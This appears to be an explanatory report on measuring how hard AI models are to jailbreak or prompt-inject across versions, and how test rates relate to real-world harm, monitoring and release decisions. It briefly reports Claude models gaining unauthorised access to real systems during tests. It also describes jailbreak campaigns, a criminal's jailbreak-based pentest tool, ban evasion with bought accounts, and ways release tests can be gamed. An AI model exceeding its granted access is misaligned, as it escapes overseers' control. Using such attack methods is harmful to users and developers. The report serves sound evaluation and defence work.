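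The rate also depends on the type of injection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 3.8% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 18 attempts. With a 0.05% success rate, the attacker would need nearly 1,400 attempts for the same chance.

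Testing both models with an attacker that played no part in the training would show how far the improvement extends. Suppose GPT-Red's success rate fell from 40% on an old model to 0.1% on a new one, while an independent attacker's fell from 40% to 20%. The new model would be more resistant in general, but by a factor of two rather than 400. If both rates fell to 0.1%, the developer would have good evidence that the training had produced general resistance.

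Independence is a matter of degree. A second attacker built from the same base model, or trained on the same published jailbreaks, will tend to try similar attacks. Human testers, an attacker built on another company's model, or methods published after the training ended would be a better test. An attacker also stops being independent once the developer has used its results to fix the model. Developers therefore need a supply of new attackers, or an outside tester who reports success rates but withholds the attacks until after the release decision.

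Goals need the same protection as attacks. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, but it took its 264 requests from about 12,000 public ones, so developers could train their models to refuse those requests when they are asked without an attack. Maple and colleagues plan to use private requests in future. MLCommons also selected requests by how models responded, keeping only those to which at least two of 12 models had responded unsafely. If a tester selects goals because the old version failed on them, the new version gets the same unearned advantage as it does from replayed attacks.

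Testers can combine a fixed set of attack goals, reused for every release, with a fresh set that nobody has trained on. They need to run both versions on both sets. If the attack success rate falls from 10% to 2% on the fixed goals but only from 10% to 7% on the fresh ones, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the fixed goals.

### Did the same goals break?

When testers use the same attack goals on both versions, they can compare the results goal by goal. For example, an attacker might succeed on 60 of 1,000 goals against the old version and 45 against the new one.

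| | Broken on new version | Not broken on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Broken on old version | 20 | 40 |
| Not broken on old version | 25 | 915 |

The developer has fixed 40 goals, and 25 others have newly broken. The remaining 935 had the same result both times, so they don't favour either version. If the two versions were equally robust, each of the 65 goals that changed would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic, known as McNemar's, is

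z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86,

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. A split at least this uneven would therefore occur about 6% of the time by chance (8% by an exact calculation). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.1 points worse to 3.1 points better. The new version is probably more robust, but the evidence falls short of the usual 5% standard.

The same totals of 60 and 45 could have produced a different result. If the developer had fixed 15 goals and none had newly broken, the p-value would be about 0.00006. If testers treated the paired campaigns as separate samples, they would get 0.13 in both cases. Testers who publish only totals therefore leave out much of their evidence.

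The 25 newly broken goals deserve attention whatever the p-value, because they may reveal flaws that the update introduced. Some of them probably broke by chance, since both attackers and targets behave somewhat randomly. Running the campaign twice on the old version shows roughly how many goals newly break by chance. If about 25 goals hold in the first run but break in the second, the update may have introduced no flaws.

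The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the goals change independently. If one new trick broke 20 of the 25, those 20 changes are one large problem for the developer, and the p-value is less reliable than it looks. A small p-value doesn't correct for a new attacker or a biased judge, and a larger campaign would make the result more precise without fixing either problem.

### How much harder did the attack become?

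If a persistent attacker breaks nearly every goal on both versions, testers can compare how much effort the attacks took. This is harder when some searches are what statisticians call censored, meaning they ended without success and testers know only that success would have taken longer than the budget allowed.

Suppose testers run ten sessions against each version and limit each session to 5,000 requests. Nine sessions succeed against the old version, after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on up to 4,500 requests. Four succeed against the new version, after 800, 1,600, 2,400 and 3,200 requests.

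| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average requests in successful sessions | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Requests by which half of all sessions succeeded | 2,500 | more than 5,000 |
| Total requests per success | about 3,060 | 9,500 |

The average number of requests in successful sessions makes attacks seem to have become easier, because it leaves out the six sessions that failed. The number of requests by which half of all sessions succeed takes the failed sessions into account, and testers can calculate it exactly whenever at least half of the sessions succeed. Total requests divided by total successes also includes the failed sessions, but it is a good summary only if the chance of success per request stays constant.

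Sessions sometimes end at different points, for instance because of a technical fault. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, takes this into account. At each success it multiplies the share of sessions still without one by

1 − (successes at that point) / (sessions still running).

If one of ten sessions succeeds after 800 requests, 90% are still without a success. If another session then breaks down after 1,000 requests, eight are still running when the next success comes after 1,600. The estimated share without a success falls to 0.9 × 7/8, or 79%. This method works only if sessions are cut short for reasons unrelated to the attacker's prospects. If testers abandon sessions that are going badly for the attacker, attacks will seem faster than they are.

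Anthropic measured effort in this way when it updated the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. It used a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. 智东西 reports that this cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the classifier versions in the same order. The researchers then counted the requests Anvil needed before half of the sessions produced a substantial leak.

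| Protected model | Early classifier | Current classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times |

The similar increases for two models make it less likely that either was a fluke. They are also more informative than a success rate, which depends on when the testers stop. If each request to Opus 5.5 has a constant chance of success, the same classifier updates can produce very different pairs of rates depending on that stopping point.

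| Requests allowed per session | Success rate, early classifier | Success rate, current classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 2,631 | 50% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 99.5% | 79% |

With 20,000 requests per session, the updates would seem to have made little difference, and with 100, both versions would seem nearly secure. The number of requests needed for half of the sessions to succeed rises by a factor of 3.4 at any budget large enough for that many to succeed.

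The threefold increase could still overstate the improvement against an attacker with new ideas. All 79 sessions began with known strategies, and Anthropic had used Anvil to improve the classifiers it was now testing. Anvil could adapt its approach, which makes this a much better test than replaying fixed attacks, but a different attacker might have gotten past the new classifiers sooner.

### What a version comparison should report

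A reader needs at least the following to judge whether a new version is harder to attack:

- the exact model versions, system prompts and safeguards, and the dates of the tests;
- the attackers, and whether the developer trained either version on their attacks;
- the results of the old and new attackers against both versions;
- results for at least one attacker and one set of goals that played no part in training;
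- the budget for each goal, the meaning of an attempt, and the rule for stopping;
- the judge, which should be the same for all the responses, and its error rates on each version;
- the numbers of goals fixed, newly broken and broken on both versions, by category and with a confidence interval for the change;
- the effort spent on searches that failed as well as on those that succeeded;
- how often each version refuses harmless requests;
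- how often each version completes the harmful tasks with its safeguards off.

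## Does a lower rate in tests mean less harm in use?

A new version of a model can be harder to attack than the old one and still lead to more harm, because the attack success rate is only one factor in the total:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × share of successes that nobody stops in time × harm per success.

Pre-release tests mostly measure the success rate. The other factors depend on how useful the model is to attackers and on what the developer does after release. In this invented example, the harm triples even though the success rate falls tenfold.

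| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attempts | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Successes | 500 | 500 |
| Share that nobody stops in time | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per remaining success, in arbitrary units | 1 | 3 |
| Total harm | 250 | 750 |

The new model is more capable, so it attracts more attackers and each successful attack does more damage. The lower rate still prevented a lot of harm, because at the old rate of 0.5% the new model would have caused 7,500 units of harm.

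A million hostile attempts is realistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies sent Claude over 16 million messages through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They were distilling Claude, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Much of this traffic probably needed no jailbreak, because a request for coding help looks the same whoever sends it.

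Prompt injection lets one attacker make a million attempts with almost no effort. GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. If an attacker hid an equally effective injection on a popular web page and AI agents read the page a million times, the injection would succeed about 500 times.

If the attempts are independent, the number of successes will be close to 500 (between 456 and 544 in 95% of cases). Attempts that share a universal jailbreak are not independent. If somebody publishes one that works 80% of the time, and 1% of the million attempts use it, those 10,000 attempts produce 8,000 successes and the total rises to about 8,500. If there is a one in ten chance that this happens, the expected number of successes is about 1,300, but the actual number will be close to either 500 or 8,500.

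### Leaks of hidden reasoning in real traffic

Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning allows an unusually direct comparison between tests and use. Distillers want the reasoning because it makes better training material than the answers alone. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model Anthropic trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

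智东西 reports that as Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect this reasoning, it measured them by replaying fixed attacks, running Anvil, and counting how often extraction attempts in real traffic succeeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
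| Success rate in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Real attackers' success rate on Opus 5 fell by a factor of only 2.3, so the nearly 80-fold fall for fixed attacks greatly overstated the improvement. Anvil's threefold increase in effort is much closer to 2.3, though it was measured on other models.

On Fable 5.1, real attackers did worse than Anvil's results suggest. If their chance of success had fallen to a third of its earlier level, about 11% of attempts would still have succeeded, rather than 0%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. By the rule of three, no successes in 5,000 attempts would put the true rate below 0.06%, but no successes in 50 would only put it below about 6%.

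Anthropic cautions that it introduced other protections in the same period, so the fall in real traffic can't all be due to Anvil. 许 describes several of them:

- API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which removes one way of retrying an extraction.
- Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits.
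- Since September 24, customers have had to pay for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
- Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of their first attack.

The limit on editing conversations covers Fable 5.1 but not Opus 5, which may be one reason the success rate fell further on Fable 5.1.

Bans can also lower the success rate by changing the mix of attackers. Suppose skilled attackers make 200 of every 1,000 attempts and succeed 80% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 3% of the time. The overall rate is 18.4%. If bans remove 70% of the skilled attempts, it falls to 8.4%, almost exactly as on Opus 5, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Charging for blocked requests could have the opposite effect. If it mainly drives away casual attackers, the overall success rate will rise even though the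 number of successes falls.

The amount of data that attackers obtain is therefore a better measure of harm than their success rate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If the success rate everywhere had fallen only 2.3-fold, as on Opus 5, distillers must also have made fewer attempts or got less from each success, by a combined factor of between 4 and 44. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different sets of models, but it suggests that much of the reduction came from something other than the lower success rate. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers.

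Anthropic could separate the causes by giving a new classifier to a random half of accounts for a few weeks and changing nothing else. The main difficulty is that attackers who run many accounts would soon notice which ones had the weaker classifier and move their traffic there. Assigning linked accounts to the same half would help, if the company can identify them.

### Misuse after release

For most other kinds of misuse, developers publish cases and counts, but nobody has published a success rate in real traffic. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of offending accounts would be about 1,700 if it caught half of them and over 16,000 if it caught 5%. The number of banned accounts would rise if detection improved, even if misuse stayed the same.

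Published cases are even less suitable for calculating a rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO quotes the report's warning that these cases "aren't typical misuse". They are the most notable ones. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop highlights one of them, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

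The cases are more useful as evidence about how attackers work. In its analysis of the 832 accounts, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now stand out for how they orchestrate AI systems rather than for their technical skill. A test that scores one answer at a time can miss a well-organised operation, because each step may look harmless.

One case from July 2026 shows how a jailbreak turns into a product. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. On March 31, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. By June 21, Trim was advertising a tool built on the jailbreaks that scans websites for vulnerabilities and produces a report in under ten minutes. Trim had bought access to Claude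 from a reseller for $4, and offered free access to the first 50 testers. Those testers would not need to know how to jailbreak a model, so counting only the people who can would understate the number who benefit.

Trim claimed that one of the methods works in 90% of attempts. Franco's tree search succeeded on only 8.52% of goals against Opus 4.8, the model in Trim's tool. This gap doesn't show that the tests were wrong. Trim was selling something and may have exaggerated, and Claude might answer many of an honest professional's questions about web security without a jailbreak. It is also unclear how much damage the jailbreaks make possible, since the tool includes 14 conventional scanning programs that work without Claude.

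Some successful attacks may do no harm. Willison (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. The security researcher Katie Moussouris called this "the model working as intended", because defenders need such help. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1, released a few months later, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A test in June that counted such help as a successful attack would have counted something Anthropic soon decided to allow.

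Bug bounties connect tests with use more directly, because people attack the safeguards that customers face. Anthropic's early Constitutional Classifiers show the risk of relying on automated results alone. Sharma and colleagues reported that a prototype had resisted universal jailbreaks and that an updated version did about as well on synthetic tests, but participants in the public demo then found a universal jailbreak of the updated version. Anthropic now also invites security researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after release.

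GPT-Red practised prompt injection on a simulation and then succeeded against OpenAI's live vending machine. This is the best evidence that prompt injection attacks developed in tests can also work on a live system.

An attack success rate doesn't measure harm that no attacker intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, without anyone having jailbroken them. The testers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

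### How monitoring changes a rate

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the developer bans the account. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q, then

P(success before a ban) = p / (p + q(1 − p)).

| Success rate per attempt | No bans | 1% of failures lead to a ban | 10% of failures lead to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
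| 0.5% | 100% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

A sufficiently patient attacker who faces no bans succeeds at either rate, and the lower rate only makes the attack take longer. If the developer bans attackers, the lower rate also prevents most of the successes. Making bans ten times as likely helps about as much as making the model ten times as hard to break, so a developer with good monitoring can tolerate a higher success rate than one without it.

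This protection weakens if attackers can easily get new accounts. With a success rate of 0.05% per attempt and a 1% chance of a ban after each failure, someone with 20 accounts has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. At the $4 per account that Trim paid, 20 accounts would cost $80. The three companies that distilled Claude sent fewer than 700 messages per account on average, so they could lose many accounts and still continue.

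How much a fast ban helps depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Someone who sends one request per second can make 7,200 attempts in two hours, and at a success rate of 0.05% has a 97% chance of at least one success by then. A ban after two hours therefore usually comes too late to stop an attacker who needs a single answer, but long before a distiller has collected the millions of answers they need.

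Monitoring also makes errors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, then out of ten million conversations the method would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 100,000. With that many false alarms, a developer can't ban every flagged user, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review.

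Since June 2026, this method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so earlier counts of misuse were too low.

Some attackers are hard to ban because they act through someone else's account. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim. Criminals also steal business customers' login details, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that this misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But many businesses want Anthropic to keep none of their data, so Anthropic proposes storing the data needed for monitoring in cloud systems that the customer controls. A success rate of 0.05% could therefore lead to more harm through one customer's accounts than through another's, even if both use the same model.

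### How patching changes a rate

Monitoring can also reveal new attack methods, which the developer can then block. Suppose the 8,000 successes from the published jailbreak in the earlier example would have been spread evenly over 80 days. If the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak after two days, only 200 of them happen. A developer that took all 80 days would see 40 times as many, even if its model had the same success rate on the day of release. This assumes that the patch stops the underlying method. If attackers can get around it by rewording the jailbreak, the successes will soon resume.

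Anthropic planned for this in its May 2025 safeguards report, which lists monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response to new jailbreaks alongside the classifiers. The company also expected the safeguards' effectiveness to change over time and promised to keep checking whether they were sufficient.

### Models that developers can't patch

Developers lose most of these remedies when they release a model's weights for anyone to download. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. It refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject.

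One of these jailbreaks took about 15 minutes of effort. Somebody had published it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on every request to the new one. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were probably useful to an attacker. A developer who had tested only direct requests would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

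Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company can still add classifiers, ban accounts and block the public jailbreak. It can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. Someone running a downloaded copy can make unlimited attempts in private, so even a success rate of 0.1% would give them a 95% chance of at least one success within 3,000 attempts. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A low success rate therefore offers much less protection for open weights than for a monitored service. However, a downloaded copy's capabilities stay fixed, so it may add less to what attackers can do as other tools overtake it.

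Strengthening a well-protected model also prevents less harm when attackers can switch to a less protected one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker tries one model after another until they give up, get caught or find one that breaks. Trim's tutorial recommended three other companies' models for requests that Claude refused. If better safeguards stop 500 attackers from succeeding on one model, but 60% of those attackers get equally good help elsewhere, the safeguards have prevented 200 successes overall.

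### Are tests close enough to real attacks?

Test rates arguably track real risk well enough to guide work on safeguards. An engineer choosing between two classifiers needs to know which is better, but doesn't need to forecast the amount of harm. In Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning, the fixed attacks, Anvil and real traffic all showed an improvement. Real attackers also use many methods that testers know about. Some jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests had components that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes, and the DeepSeek jailbreak was already on social media. A developer who tests against such methods and blocks them will hinder many ordinary attackers.

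The opposing argument is that the attackers who matter most differ too much from those in tests for a lower rate to mean less harm. When Anthropic set its goal for internal red-teaming in February 2026, it wrote that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. These attackers can combine several models, buy accounts in bulk and choose goals that no tester has thought of. They may also account for most of the harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a campaign from late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. If 499 of 500 successful attacks each caused $1,000 of damage and the other caused $100 million, preventing half of the small ones would barely change the total.

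Test rates are probably good enough for choosing between classifiers, as long as the attacker can adapt, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much harm a release will cause. Evidence that they work even for choosing between classifiers is still thin. If tests and real traffic agree on which of two classifiers is better, that is weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would agree half the time. A developer could get stronger evidence by ranking five classifiers on both measures, since unrelated measures would produce the same order only once in 120 times. The five would have to run in the same weeks on similar traffic, because otherwise both measures could improve over time for unrelated reasons.

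## How are these numbers used in release decisions?

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, which describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests behind the release decision. Attack success rates appear there among dozens of other results. Developers use these rates to help decide which safeguards to add, but the numerical limits in release rules mostly concern what a model can do rather than how often attackers succeed.

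### Attack figures in the newest system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) gives several kinds of attack figures. OpenAI reports how often the model resisted attacks, and the table converts this into how often they succeeded.

| Attack | Unit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts, cybersecurity | per prompt | 41% | 8.5% |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts, high-risk biology | per prompt | 94.2% | 2.7% |
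| GPT-Red, indirect prompt injection | average per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's collected prompt injections | within 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The first two rows cover the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the finished product. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on these prompts, because attackers such as GPT-Red wrote them to get past earlier GPT models. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the advantage any new version has on a test built from its predecessors' failures. In a public post about Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports the cybersecurity result as a refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

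Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, one whose attacks OpenAI had kept out of the training data. This is good design because it tests Astra on unfamiliar attacks, but the published rates pool the two halves. An overall rate of 8.5% is consistent with anything from 0% to 17% on the held-out half.

GPT-Red's success rate fell 18-fold in the third row, while Gray Swan's fell only about threefold in the fourth. The units explain some of this difference, but over 15 independent queries, 3.77% and 0.21% would become 44% and 3.1%, still a 14-fold fall. Training probably explains much of the rest, because OpenAI trained Astra with GPT-Red's approach, while Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from outside OpenAI. A customer who wants to let Astra read untrusted email should pay more attention to the 8.5%.

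OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks of Astra with its safeguards on. One part of this search took about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing power used by the target. The attackers could read Astra's hidden reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on a cybersecurity benchmark, but searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations. It doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found, so readers can't calculate a discovery rate.

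Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require that it unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. If each organisation counts as one trial, four failures give a 95% upper bound of 53% on the chance that a similar organisation would succeed. OpenAI's own attackers did find jailbreaks, so the outside organisations may have been less able to find them. The mitigations may also have already removed the jailbreaks they would have found, or OpenAI's own discoveries may not have met the criteria either.

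Anthropic released its September model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model without all of them. Because their safeguards differ, an attack success rate measured on one form is weak evidence about the other.

The denominator of a success rate is easily lost, as with a figure from the system card for the earlier Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the 319-page document, lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injections against Fable 5 as a coding agent, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, which would make Fable 5 very hard to attack. It could also be the success rate per attempt, in which case attacks would succeed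 within 200 attempts in 56% of scenarios, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The second reading seems more likely, because a 0.41% share would require at least 240 scenarios.

Google DeepMind summarises its safety results in model cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports. Its *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. On its responsibility page, Google writes that constant automated attacks by an internal team have "significantly" increased Gemini's protection against indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't say by how much.

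### What the companies' frameworks ask for

Each of the three companies has a framework for severe risks that starts from the model's abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

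OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for the biological tests. For instance, a score of 31% on a virology troubleshooting test indicates High ability, and a correlation of 0.6 on a test of predicting how virus shells assemble is a preliminary sign of Critical ability. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus shell test. The table of jailbreak results includes confidence intervals but no threshold for passing.

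Crossing an ability threshold has direct consequences. When OpenAI found that Astra might reach the Critical level, it began pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it expanded its tests of the safeguards. The attack figures had a less definite role. They went into an internal safeguards report, a Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation partly on that report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) also assesses capabilities before safeguards.

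Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judges the overall level of risk. In July 2026, its argument for Claude Opus 5 was partly that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. The goal of world-class internal red-teaming, which Anthropic declared complete in October 2026, comes from a separate roadmap and concerns how good the attackers are. A company could meet it and then find that its next model was easy to break, and doing so would not settle whether to release the model.

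Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1, April 17) identifies ability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further mitigations, and sets out how to detect when a model reaches them. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the previous version to dangerous weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Since September 2025 the company has also described its assessments as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). An attack success rate can be evidence for such a determination, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

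### Outside requirements

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains no maximum attack success rate. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk set their own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and hold back a model that does not meet them. Their safeguards have to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and they normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

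Government testers, such as CAISI in the US and UK AISI in Britain, can supply evidence that a developer's own staff might miss. Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against the others. It also gave them the classifiers' scores, internal documents on the safeguards and a list of known vulnerabilities. Their findings included universal jailbreaks that split a harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. The testing is voluntary, and the arrangement doesn't require Anthropic to get either institute's approval for a release.

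Governments can still influence a release informally. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Such a preview gives testers more time before the number of possible attackers grows.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). In their example, the developer first has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how attackers behave to predict how much additional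 harm the assistant would cause. Finally, it compares the prediction with a limit set in advance.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the steps connect. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to carry out some serious attack. Without the assistant 0.2% of them succeed, and with its unrestricted help 1% would, so an unguarded release would add eight successful attacks a year. The safeguards make people find a jailbreak first. If both discoveries and decisions to give up happen at constant rates, then

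share who find a jailbreak before giving up = T / (T + H),

where T is the average time before an attacker gives up and H is the average time needed to find a jailbreak.

| Step | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successes a year without safeguards | 8 | threat analysis and tests of how much the model helps |
| Hours to find a jailbreak (H) | 75 | the red team found four in 300 hours |
| Hours before an attacker gives up (T) | 25 | a judgement about attackers |
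| Share who find one | 25% | 25 / (25 + 75) |
| Extra successes a year with safeguards | 2 | 25% of 8 |

The second row uses the inverse of the discovery rate. If the developer's limit is one extra success a year, the model fails, and H would have to rise to 175 hours for it to pass.

Four discoveries are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for H runs from 29 to 275 hours, which corresponds to a range from 3.7 down to 0.7 extra successes, so the red-team result is consistent with both passing and failing. By the rule of three, even 300 hours without a discovery would only show that H is probably at least 100 hours. The developer would need 525 hours without a discovery to support the required 175.

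The other inputs to the estimate matter just as much, and red-teaming can't measure them. If attackers persist for 100 hours on average instead of 25, the estimate more than doubles, to 4.6 extra successful attacks a year. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that anyone can learn in an hour, it rises to 7.7. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep measuring after release and respond before the estimated risk passes the limit. At the 7.7 rate, a published jailbreak that works for a month adds about 0.6 successful attacks, while one that the developer blocks within two days adds 0.04.

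A safety case makes these assumptions visible, so critics can dispute a particular number. But a precise-looking total can hide how much of it is guesswork. For example, nobody has good data on how long people who want to build a weapon will spend trying to get help from a chatbot.

### Four rules for release

Few developers will complete a full safety case for every release, so simpler rules are tempting. The most common proposal is to release a model only if testers find no universal jailbreak within a fixed amount of effort. Suppose the rule requires 200 hours of testing, and finding a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours on average. If the discovery rate is constant, the model will pass 14% of the time. If the developer stops testing after 50 hours, the model will pass 61% of the time.

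Repeating the test has a similar effect. A developer who patches the model after each failed test and tries again has a 52% chance of passing at least once in five tries, even if the patches have no effect. A reader who sees only the final campaign would think the model had withstood 200 hours of attacks.

A second rule sets a maximum attack success rate. If the maximum were 1%, Astra would fail on every category of fixed jailbreak prompts, where attacks succeeded 1.7% to 8.5% of the time, and on Gray Swan's prompt injections. It would pass on GPT-Red's injections, so whoever chooses the test can determine whether the model passes.

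The easiest way to pass a limit on the attack discovery rate is to test with a weak attacker. Based on the results in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Opus 4.8 would meet a 1% limit when tested with fixed disguises but far exceed it when tested with tree search. A developer could also lower the measured rate by stopping work on each goal after its first success, or by adding goals on which attackers rarely succeed.

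Under a third rule, a new version must be no worse than the previous one. This is attractive because both versions can face the same test, so some errors cancel. But a developer can pass by rerunning old attacks that it has already fixed, and a small decline in safety is hard to detect. If the attack success rate rises by a tenth with each release, say from 5% to 5.5%, a test with 1,000 goals will usually not detect the change, and after eight releases the rate will have more than doubled. The rule also doesn't account for the model's growing abilities, which make each successful attack more dangerous.

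A rule that allows no decline in safety from earlier models can also be too strict. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher alignment risk (the risk from the model's own behaviour, rather than from attackers) than earlier Sonnet models, but released it in June 2026 because the risk was still very low. Such a rule would have prevented this release, which was reasonable if the absolute level of risk is what matters.

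The fourth rule sets a minimum cost for breaking the model. It comes closest to what a safety case needs, because the cost helps determine how many attackers give up. It is also the easiest rule to manipulate, by changing how cost is defined. FAR.AI's figures for breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity ranged from $24 to $954 depending on the calculation, so the model could pass or fail a $500 minimum on the same data.

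### Patching what the testers found

All four rules are vulnerable to a developer that fixes the discovered flaws and then tests only those flaws again. Suppose a model has 20 flaws and an attacker finds each with a probability of 20%. A campaign finds about four, the developer fixes them, and the success rate falls to zero when the old attacks are replayed. About 16 flaws remain, and a new search by the same attacker would find about three of them.

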